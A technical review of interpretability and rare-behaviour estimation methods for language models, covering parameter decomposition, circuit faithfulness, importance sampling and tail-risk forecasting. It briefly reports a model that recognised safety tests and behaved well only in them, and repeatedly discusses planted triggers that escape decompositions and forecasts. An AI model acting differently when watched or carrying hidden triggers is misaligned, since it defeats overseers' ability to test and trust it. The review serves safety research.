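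When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of parts available to VPD from half to four times that of the main decomposition, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed roughly constant. In SAEs, by contrast, extra features can keep subdividing common concepts. The number of available parts does not seem to limit VPD in this model, but the count of active parts excludes any that the model needs less than once per million tokens.

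### How strict the test should be

A decomposition that withstood every possible ablation would not necessarily be better. Unneeded parts can each add a little noise to the output, which normally cancels out. Suppose a model has 10,000 such parts on some input, half of which raise one logit by 0.01 each while the other half lower it by 0.01 each. Random masks shift this logit by about 0.3, but an unrestricted adversary can remove all 5,000 parts that raise it, lowering it by 50. This ruins the model's prediction, although none of these parts contributes to it in any useful sense.

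Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give a theoretical example in which requiring full robustness would rule out a valid decomposition. They do not know how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring it for the ablations researchers would realistically perform, on the inputs they care about, and argue that a failure on a few data points may cause limited problems if an edited model behaves as expected on the vast majority. This standard is too weak for rare behaviours, because those few data points may be the ones that matter. Someone checking a rare behaviour would have to include the inputs that trigger it among those on which the decomposition must hold.

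Bushnaq and colleagues also think that a better search and better training could make VPD substantially more robust than it is now. Another weakness is that the importance values mostly sort parts into needed and unneeded, whereas real effects range from negligible to large. They propose predicting a cut-off for each part instead, so that a researcher could choose between a short, rough explanation and a longer, more accurate one. The model is also small, so nobody can yet assume that the method will work as well on one thousands of times larger.

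### Directions that matter for some samples

Removal is not the only way to test importance on each input. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for directions in weight space along which a small change strongly affects some samples and barely affects others. Their method, L3D, pairs each sample with another chosen at random. It measures the divergence *D* between the model's two outputs and calculates the gradient ∇*D*, which records how *D* would change with each weight. Training then finds a set of directions that can rebuild every such gradient from only a few members:

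∇*D* ≈ *V*ₒᵤₜ Λ *V*ᵢₙ ∇*D*

*V*ᵢₙ measures how strongly the gradient depends on each direction, Λ keeps only the strongest directions, and *V*ₒᵤₜ converts those directions back into changes to the weights. Chrisman and colleagues score a direction's impact on one sample by averaging its absolute strength over many random partners.

Merullo and colleagues studied memorisation with a curvature method that averages over all tokens before finding directions. L3D keeps each sample's gradient separate, so a direction that matters on only a few samples can still stand out on them.

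Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on a network that passes five features through two dimensions, like the superposition example with three features. L3D found five directions, one for each feature. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the outputs for samples containing its feature, with small effects on features that overlapped with it. The directions left 19% of the gradient unexplained, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features. They also applied L3D to a language model and an image model, but describe those results as preliminary.

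A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes, so L3D can miss components that back each other up. When A and B are both active, slightly weakening either one leaves min(1, A + B) at 1, so the gradient is zero and L3D detects no effect from either detector. Random masks would reveal the pair's effect in half of all draws, because they can weaken both detectors a lot at once.

### Circuits that are readable but unfaithful

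Circuit research usually tests many components at once, but in only one combination. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls a circuit faithful if ablating every connection outside it leaves the model's behaviour on a task unchanged. A circuit can pass this test and still omit something important. In the C and D example, a circuit that leaves out both would pass, because removing them together changes nothing.

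The score also depends on the values that replace the ablated components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method could greatly alter a circuit's score. They argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. When the values come from a similar prompt, for example, the circuit can rely on everything the two prompts have in common, which it would have to supply itself if the values were zeros.

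Errors can also cancel when the score is averaged over prompts, as they can in average loss. A circuit that favours the correct answer by 2 logits more than the model does on one prompt and 2 logits less on another would seem to reproduce the model perfectly.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, leaving each neuron with only a few connections, to make their circuits easier to understand. They then pruned the models further to isolate the components responsible for simple tasks. The resulting circuits often contained neurons that corresponded to natural concepts.

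In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually yielded smaller circuits than an ordinary model with the same task loss, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then found four kinds of mismatch between the circuits and the models they came from.

Pruning could find a circuit even for a nonsensical task. In the normal task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". Drori changed the required answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for a similar loss on the real one. This difference is some evidence that pruning reflects the model, but finding a small, accurate circuit does not prove that the model was already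 using it.

Some circuits also worked differently from the original model. In the pronoun task, one attention head focused on the name in the full model but attended equally to every word in the pruned circuit, which compensated by keeping only nodes that responded strongly to names. Individual nodes also changed function. One node that was active on male names in the full model responded to female names in the pruned circuit, with the opposite sign.

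The fourth mismatch appeared on inputs outside the sample used for pruning. In prompts such as "when mia was at the store, alex urged", the correct pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned only on prompts in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right on 89% of these prompts and 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 circuits with a low loss. Many of them gave the correct answer a probability near zero when the genders matched, as the second rule would.

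Drori used zero ablation because it usually produced smaller circuits than mean ablation. This is the opposite of the earlier finding that a model cut down to one task must keep more components when the removed ones are set to zero than when they are set to their means. In hindsight, Drori suspects that mean ablation might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. Choosing the ablation method that gives the smallest circuit for a given loss may therefore favour the less faithful method.

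The normalisation step also helped small circuits succeed. Pruning makes the model's internal values smaller, and the final normalisation then enlarges what remains, so a few nodes that push weakly towards the right answer can have the effect of many. Rushing and Nanda found that the same step contributes to self-repair. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. For the two-name task, these larger circuits generalised better in one model and worse in a smaller one, so fixing the scaling did not solve the whole problem.

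These experiments use very small models and simple tasks, and Drori concludes only that the pruning method is flawed. Sparse training might still make models easier to understand. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher involved in parameter decomposition reports similar problems and suggests that pruning can discard important nodes when the effects of removing them happen to cancel out. The researcher proposes letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate. The adversary would have to make the same choices for a whole batch of inputs, so that it couldn't exploit random noise.

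Replacing part of a model can cause the same problem as pruning it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, notes that a transcoder may produce the right outputs by a different method, just as different algorithms can sort the same list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small model whose true circuit is known. The model used a computation with several successive steps, but the transcoder matched its behaviour with a sum of single-step computations.

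Even a faithful circuit covers only the task that researchers chose. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* notes that one component can have different functions on different subsets of inputs, so it tries to explain individual weights across the whole training distribution. Researchers who study a component only on a common task may miss a second role it has in a rare one.

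### Mechanisms missing from the sample

VPD has an advantage over average effect when a behaviour is rare but present in its training text. Suppose that the behaviour occurs on a share *f* of tokens and needs *k* parts. Marking those parts as needed costs a penalty of *λ* for each one, or *fλk* on average over all tokens. If leaving them out would raise the divergence by *d* on the relevant tokens, keeping them saves *fd*. Keeping them is worthwhile if

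*fd* > *fλk*, or *d* > *λk*

The behaviour's frequency, *f*, cancels out, so in principle a strong mechanism is as worth including for a rare behaviour as for a common one. In practice, the training signal is still proportional to *f*, so VPD may learn a rare mechanism very slowly.

If *f* is zero in the sample, both sides are zero and nothing favours keeping the parts. For example, a model may have a planted trigger that never appears in the text used for the decomposition. Removing the trigger's mechanism changes no output in that text, so every part involved can have an importance of zero. A longer adversarial search does not help, because it tries new combinations of parts on the same inputs. The parts and the remainder must still add up to the original weights, so together they still include the mechanism's weights, but nothing in training pushes those weights into parts of their own.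 L3D has the same limitation, since it uses only the gradients of the samples it receives.

The same limit applies to testing. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the divergence under adversarial ablation on 128 passages of 512 tokens, or 65,536 tokens. A behaviour that occurs independently on one token in a million would have about a 6% chance of appearing in that sample at least once.

In an extreme example, Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active parts, and suppressing a few of these made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete while hardly affecting the other. The rest of GPT-2's knowledge had no influence on the result. Christensen and Smith warn that when the data covers so little of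 a model, the decomposition can use the unused parts to build computation that the original never performed. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time, so that the new parts had to work alongside the original ones.

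## Estimating behaviours too rare to sample

Testing a component on one input at a time requires an input on which the behaviour occurs. If nobody has one, a researcher can run the model on random inputs until the behaviour appears. If it occurs on one input in ten million, the researcher needs about 30 million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A single occurrence also gives only a rough estimate of the probability. An estimate with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences, or a billion inputs. If ablating a component made the behaviour 100 times rarer, estimating its probability in the ablated model with the same precision would require 100 billion inputs. A sample with no occurrences gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

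Several methods try to estimate the probability of rare behaviours with far fewer runs than direct sampling needs. They require a test that detects the behaviour, but not an example of it in advance.

### One output token as the behaviour

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem for a model *M*, a distribution of inputs *D* and a yes-or-no test *C* of the output. The aim is to estimate

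Pr(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1), where *x* is drawn from *D*

In their experiments, the behaviour is the output of one particular token. The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness comes from the input. They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, Spanish words in random order, and pieces of Python code that always end in a colon. Each token is independent of the others, so the text is not natural, but the exact probability of an input can be calculated.

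The models were small transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,536 times, so random sampling would miss most targets.

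### Searching for inputs with importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, one that produces the behaviour more often, and corrects for the change by weighting each result. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of an input under the original distribution and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the new one, then

Pr(behaviour) = mean, over inputs drawn from *q*, of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) if the behaviour occurs, otherwise 0]

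Suppose a model outputs a certain token only when three positions in the input hold three particular tokens, which have probabilities of 1/100, 1/100 and 1/1,000. The behaviour's probability is one in ten million. If a researcher draws each of these tokens with a probability of 1/2 instead, the behaviour occurs on one input in eight, and each occurrence has a weight of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 1/8, or 8 × 10⁻⁷. If 125 of 1,000 inputs produce the behaviour, the estimate is

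125 × 8 × 10⁻⁷ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁷

Its standard error is about 8%. Random sampling would need about 1.4 billion inputs to do as well.

Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the researcher doesn't know that another, equally rare combination of tokens at the same three positions also produces the behaviour. The true probability is then two in ten million. The new distribution makes the unknown combination about eight times rarer, so a sample of 1,000 inputs will almost certainly not include it, and the estimate will be half the true probability. If the combination did appear, its weight would be about 8, and the estimate would be about 0.008, or 40,000 times too high. The average is correct because these extremely rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

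Wu and Hilton tested two ways to choose *q*. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes a token more likely if it tends to raise the target's logit. At position *i*,

*qᵢ*(*x*) ∝ *pᵢ*(*x*) *e*^(*sᵢ*(*x*)/*T*)

where *sᵢ*(*x*) uses gradients to estimate how much token *x* would raise that logit, on average, and *T* controls how far *q* departs from the original distribution. The averages in *sᵢ* depend on *q*, so the method updates the two in turn. It treats every position separately, so it can fail if the model responds to combinations, such as two matching tokens at the end of the input.

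Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input at once. If *Mₜ*(*x*) is the target's logit,

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) *e*^(*Mₜ*(*x*)/*T*)

The method can't draw inputs directly from this distribution, so it takes a random walk through the possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to *q*. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from a technique for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training.

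### Extrapolating from activations

ITGIS and MHIS both have to find inputs that produce the behaviour, and this can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is reasonable to assume that all outputs are about equally likely.

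Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a distribution to the activations or logits, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the behaviour. It doesn't need to search for inputs that trigger the behaviour. The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit and treats this gap as normally distributed.

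Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each activation just before the unembedding matrix into a part *a*, along a direction chosen for its influence on the target token, and a remainder *b*. It then combines every *a* with every *b*, including pairs from different inputs, and calculates the share of combinations that would output the target. With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations.

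Suppose the model outputs the target only when *a* and *b* are both unusually high, and each is high on one input in 10,000. If they are independent, both are high on one input in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs will probably contain none of these, but it will contain about six or seven high values of each part. Pairing every sampled value of *a* with every sampled value of *b* gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Both values are high in about 43 of them, which matches the true probability of one in 100 million.

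QLD chooses *a* and *b* to be uncorrelated, which is weaker than independence. If each were high on one in 10,000 inputs, and always on the same ones, the true probability would be one in 10,000, but an estimate that assumed independence would be 10,000 times too low. Wu and Hilton found that QLD improved with more samples only up to a point and remained worse than importance sampling, so its main limitation was the assumption of independence. QLD also gains little if the behaviour depends almost entirely on one of the two parts, because recombining them adds no new information.

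### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate,

loss = *P*/*P̂* − log(*P*/*P̂*) − 1

A perfect estimate scores zero. An estimate that is ten times too low scores 6.7, and one that is ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero has no finite score, so Wu and Hilton first converted every estimate *x* to *axᶜ* + *b*, where the constant *b* keeps the result above zero. They chose *a*, *b* and *c* separately for each method and input distribution to minimise the loss, and scored each token using a formula fitted to the other tokens. They used the best constant guess to represent random sampling.

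| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both families beat random sampling, though GLD only barely, and importance sampling did best. MHIS overtook ITGIS in the larger models, which Wu and Hilton attribute to more complex interactions between tokens. These results are averages, and performance varied widely between input distributions. On Spanish words, for example, QLD beat MHIS in all three models.

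### Counting estimates of zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that choosing *a*, *b* and *c* requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They repeated the comparison without this adjustment, on the same models and range of probabilities. They also corrected an error in the published code for QLD, which improved QLD's results.

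To score estimates of zero, they replaced the Itakura–Saito loss with a family of losses called Shifted-Power Bregman:

loss = *P*^(*α*−2) × ∫ (*t* − *P*)(*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*, from *t* = *P* to *t* = *P̂*

The small constant *ε* keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. *α* sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At *α* = 1.5, the loss is about 3 whether the estimate is ten times too high or ten times too low. At *α* = 2, the loss is nearly the same as Itakura–Saito and penalises underestimates more than overestimates.

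Parulekar and Liu also introduced GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), a method that approaches the behaviour in stages. It starts with 2,000 activations, keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token, and copies them to bring the total back to 2,000. It then moves the copies at random, without letting them fall below the level they have reached, and repeats the process. The final estimate is the product of the shares that passed each level, so a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels. The random moves follow a distribution fitted to real activations, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good that fit is.

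| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 455.9 | 453.0 | 380.2 |
| ITGIS | 225.3 | 443.0 | 706.7 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 |
| GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 |

These are average losses at *α* = 1.5. QLD now beats both importance sampling methods in every model, because importance sampling often found no input that produced the target and returned zero. At *α* = 2, QLD also beats GA-AMLS in every model. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and the loss at *α* = 2 penalises overestimates lightly.

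The size of the gap depends heavily on *ε*. With the value used for the table, an estimate of zero for a token with a probability of one in ten million receives a penalty of about 334, the same as an estimate that is wrong by a factor of nearly 29,000. The importance sampling averages therefore mostly reflect how often the methods returned zero. Someone who got an estimate of zero would not have to conclude that the behaviour is impossible, so the penalty exaggerates the practical error. But the original adjustment was too generous, because it used the known answers to replace zeros. It might be fairer to fit the adjustment on tokens common enough to sample directly and then apply it to the rare ones.

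The reference probabilities are uncertain too. If an output has a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences, so the reference value has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable targets, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at *α* = 1.5, particularly in the two-layer model.

### Whole responses

Most behaviours that matter are much more complex than a single output token. Chatbots also usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so even one fixed prompt can produce a rare behaviour.

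*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a given query. They altered the model's activations during generation to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the altered model, and used importance weights to recover the original model's probability. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly.

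The probabilities were very sensitive to wording. The estimate for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was about one in a million for one harmful query, but 19% for the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings of it.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. At intervals, their method copies partial responses that seem to be heading towards the behaviour and drops some of the others, adjusting the responses' statistical weights to compensate. The model's internal activations help identify which responses to copy. If the activations are a poor guide, the estimate becomes noisier but remains unbiased.

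### Forecasting from a small sample of queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked how a model tested on a few hundred queries will behave on many thousands. They call the probability that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability may be negligible for most queries, so the risk often comes mainly from the few queries where it is highest. The highest probability in a large set of queries will usually be greater than in a small one.

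Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c n*^(−*k*)

This is a straight line when both −log *Q*(*n*) and *n* are plotted on logarithmic scales. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, then extend it.

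Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 0.000045 and the tenth-highest, which estimates the highest among 100 queries, is two in a billion. Their negative logarithms are about 10 and 20, so the value halves when the number of queries rises from 100 to 1,000. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, it will be 5 at 10,000 queries and 2.5 at 100,000. The worst query would then have an elicitation probability of about 0.7% at 10,000 queries and 8% at 100,000, both far above anything in the test.

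The main experiments used queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful response. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was much more likely to underestimate the risk.

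Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled many responses to each query and checked them for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

Many small risks can also add up. If 500,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful response, the chance of at least one such response is over 99%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

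The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Users who adapt their queries to the model's responses break this assumption. Angell and colleagues found sensitivity to wording, which suggests fairly small changes in the queries could matter. The line also depends on only ten queries, so it can change considerably from one test set to another.

The method would fail more completely with a planted trigger, because the highest elicitation probabilities in a test set without the trigger would follow a trend unrelated to the trigger.

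### The probability ratio for a component

These methods estimate how often a model does something. To measure how much a component contributes to that behaviour, the natural quantity is the ratio

*R* = Pr(behaviour in the full model) / Pr(behaviour with the component ablated)

If ablation lowers the probability from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰, *R* is 1,000, although the change is far too small to affect an average. An *R* of 1 means the behaviour is equally common with or without the component, and an *R* below 1 means the component makes it rarer.

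For a fixed prompt and a fixed response, *R* is easy to calculate exactly. It equals *e* raised to the increase in total loss on the response, so it expresses the component's conditional effect as a ratio. *R* extends this measure to behaviours that many different inputs or responses can produce.

No published work appears to have calculated this ratio for a component over a whole distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton, and Parulekar and Liu, estimate probabilities only for intact models. Angell and colleagues come closest, because they sample from a model whose refusal direction they altered and then calculate the original model's probability. Dividing that probability by the share of the altered model's responses that are harmful would give a ratio for the alteration. But they use the altered model only to generate samples, and they adjust it to make sampling efficient.

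Estimation error is a serious obstacle to comparing a behaviour's probability in the intact and ablated models. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the error in their ratio has a standard deviation of 1.4 orders, and a 95% interval extends by a factor of nearly 600 in each direction. A measured ratio of 100 would then not be good evidence that the component matters. If importance sampling returns zero for the ablated model, the ratio is infinite, and the researcher cannot tell whether the behaviour has disappeared or the sampling failed to find it.

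Some of the error may cancel in the ratio of the probabilities with and without ablation. When Parulekar and Liu repeated their estimates for the same token, the standard deviation was typically at most 0.1 orders of magnitude for GA-AMLS and 0.04 for QLD, so most of the error was consistent for a given token. If ablation left that error unchanged, the ratio could be much more accurate than either probability. But ablation changes the distribution of activations, and with it the error. For example, if a component helps to make QLD's two parts depend on each other, removing it will make the assumption of independence more accurate and so change the estimate even if the true probability stays the same.

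Ablation can also change which inputs produce the behaviour. If it stops the behaviour on some inputs and starts it on equally many others, the effects cancel, as they can in average loss, and *R* is 1. An importance sampling distribution designed for the full model would mostly miss the new inputs, so the behaviour would seem rarer after ablation than it is, and the component would seem more important than it is. Researchers therefore have to repeat the search on the ablated model.

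In the importance sampling example with one known combination, a researcher could get a partial measure by running the ablated model on just the 125 inputs that produced the behaviour. If 5 of them still produced it, about 4% of the original behaviour would have survived. This takes only 125 more runs and avoids comparing two separate estimates, but it does not count inputs that produce the behaviour only after ablation.

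Very small probabilities are also sensitive to general damage. Suppose the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit is normally distributed, with the target 6 points behind on average and a standard deviation of 1. The target then has the highest logit on about one in a billion inputs. If ablation adds noise that raises the standard deviation to 1.2 without changing the average, this happens about 290 times as often. The component would seem to suppress the behaviour strongly, though it may have nothing to do with it. Comparing this increase with the increases for other equally rare outputs would help to reveal such damage.

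The choice of substitute value matters for the same reason. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation, they took the means from altered versions of the task's inputs. Preparing such versions requires an example of the behaviour, so for an unknown behaviour the substitute has to come from general text.

Computing time would limit the number of components that researchers could test. In the two-layer model, GA-AMLS took 408 seconds per target token and QLD took 1.33 seconds. Testing 1,000 components on a single token would therefore take nearly five days with GA-AMLS and 22 minutes with QLD, plus the time to collect new activations from each ablated model.

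Planted triggers would be a good first test. Researchers control how often a trigger appears, so they could measure the ratio directly for each component and compare it with the estimate.

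## How much of a model's behaviour an explanation should cover

After measuring a component's effect on a rare behaviour, researchers still have to decide whether an explanation of the model must include it. No explanation reproduces a large model exactly, so they have to choose which errors to accept. Some judge an explanation by its average error and some by whether it helps with a particular task. Others want a limit on how wrong it could be in the worst case.

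### Average fit

Researchers who compare SAEs and similar methods mostly rely on average fit. Olah and colleagues similarly propose judging a method by the total loss effect of the weights it keeps. Measuring average fit needs only a sample of text and some runs of the model, and it gives a number that other researchers can compare with their own.

Average fit is also hard to inflate by choosing favourable examples. Drori found a small, accurate circuit even for a nonsensical task, so researchers who choose their own task may be able to report success whatever the model does. If they have to match the model on a random sample of general text, they can't leave out the passages their explanation handles badly.

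But a crude explanation can also score well. Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher at the organisation Principles of Intelligence, gives the example of an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from the two or three before it by looking up how often each sequence occurs. Suppose an untrained network has a loss of 10.8 nats, a large language model has a loss of 2, and the n-gram model has a loss of 4. The n-gram model then accounts for 77% of the reduction in loss that the large model achieved through training, although it predicts worse than a very small modern language model. Converting the loss to equivalent compute would better reflect the size of this gap, but the result would still depend on an average.

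### Usefulness for a task

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between "pragmatic" researchers, who work on measurable safety tasks, and "ambitious" ones, who want to understand networks completely from the bottom up. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the main statement of the pragmatic position, comes from Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind and argues that even attempts at complete understanding should be judged by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

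The team reached this view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. Some new designs had lower reconstruction error, but the team could not say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be. They learned more from specific tasks. For example, they expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, which mostly proved false. But SAEs were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model can recall facts about a person or place.

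Their main example of useful but partial understanding comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features worked no better. A one-direction explanation would fit the model's behaviour very poorly on average, but it was enough to show that the tests were misleading.

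The pragmatic approach depends on choosing good test tasks. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, and still miss strategic deception. A set of test cases can also be too small to include a rare failure. The approach therefore works best for rare behaviours that researchers already suspect and can build a task around.

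### Limits on the worst case

Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers that Drori examined, defends the ambitious position in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to choose between hypotheses that are otherwise hard to distinguish. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* adds that ambitious work might eventually guarantee, for instance, that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs.

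In a 2025 interview, *Neel Nanda on the Race to Read AI Minds*, Nanda said he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model's complexity to give guarantees that strong. A commenter on Gao's post made the related point that models absorb more detail about the world than any human could hold.

But a guarantee might not require understanding every detail. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a simplified description of a model and proving a limit on the effect of everything it leaves out. The guarantee would be that, given this description, changing only the discarded features cannot alter an observable *X* (any measurable aspect of the model's behaviour) by more than *ε*. The idea comes from renormalisation, a set of techniques physicists use to replace fine detail with a coarser description that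 makes the same large-scale predictions. The paper is a research agenda, and its proposed tools do not exist yet.

Such a guarantee protects rare behaviours only if *X* reflects them. If *X* is average loss and *ε* is 0.01 nats, the discarded features could still change the loss by 10 nats on one token in 1,000. If *X* is the largest change in loss on any token in a specified set, the guarantee rules out such a change within that set. Greenspan and colleagues also warn about features that are "dangerously irrelevant", a term from physics. These features contribute less as the description gets coarser, but they still affect large-scale behaviour, so discarding them would be a mistake.

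*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a guarantee that applies to each input separately. Let *f*(*z*) be the full model's output on input *z*, and let *f*ᶜ(*z*) be the circuit's output when everything outside the circuit has fixed values. The circuit is robust over a region *Z* if

‖*f*ᶜ(*z*) − *f*(*z*)‖ ≤ *δ* for every *z* in *Z*

A single exception inside the region, however rare, violates this condition. But the region may consist only of inputs very close to a set of known examples, so a trigger that resembles none of those examples would be outside it.

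*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee: small changes to the dataset used to find a circuit won't change which components are certified as inside or outside it. The method repeats the search many times, deleting a random part of the dataset each time. It certifies a component only if the results for that component are consistent enough, and the certified result then holds for any dataset within a certain number of edits of the original. This protects against circuits that depend on accidents of sampling, but it can also exclude components that matter for rare behaviours. If a component matters for only three unusual examples, and the guarantee covers more than three edits, the component could be certified as outside the circuit even when all three examples are in the dataset.

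### What a proof costs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves performance guarantees for 151 very small transformers. Each model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could calculate each model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. They then looked for shorter proofs that use an explanation of how the models work.

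A model's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore usually dominates the output.

One proof uses this structure to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Because of a mathematical property of attention, a model that is right on the relevant simple inputs must also be right on more varied ones made from the same numbers. Shorter proofs need fewer checks because they treat parts of the model separately and assume that each unexplained part takes its most harmful possible value. The paper calls this assumption pessimal ablation.

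| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) | Inputs without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92 | 13,000 |
| Check simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.31 | 790,000 |
| Consider parts separately | 2 million | 70.2 | 5 million |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than running the model on every input, and loses less than five percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second, but loses another 25 points. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, running every input would be impossible even for texts of four tokens, because there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ such texts.

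Components with small average effects account for much of the difficulty of proving guarantees about a model. Zeroing the part of the attention calculation that depends on a number's position changed average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%. That part would look unimportant in an ordinary ablation study, but a proof has to allow for the most harm it could do. When several such allowances combine, the total can far exceed any error that actually occurs. For example, the main attention matrix is a product of four smaller matrices, and a very simple approximation of the product has only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each of the four separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the guarantee became worthless.

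Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up in a network. Bushnaq and colleagues have a similar problem with VPD, because an unrestricted adversary can combine thousands of tiny effects that normally cancel. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, which would take less computation but would no longer rule out exceptions.

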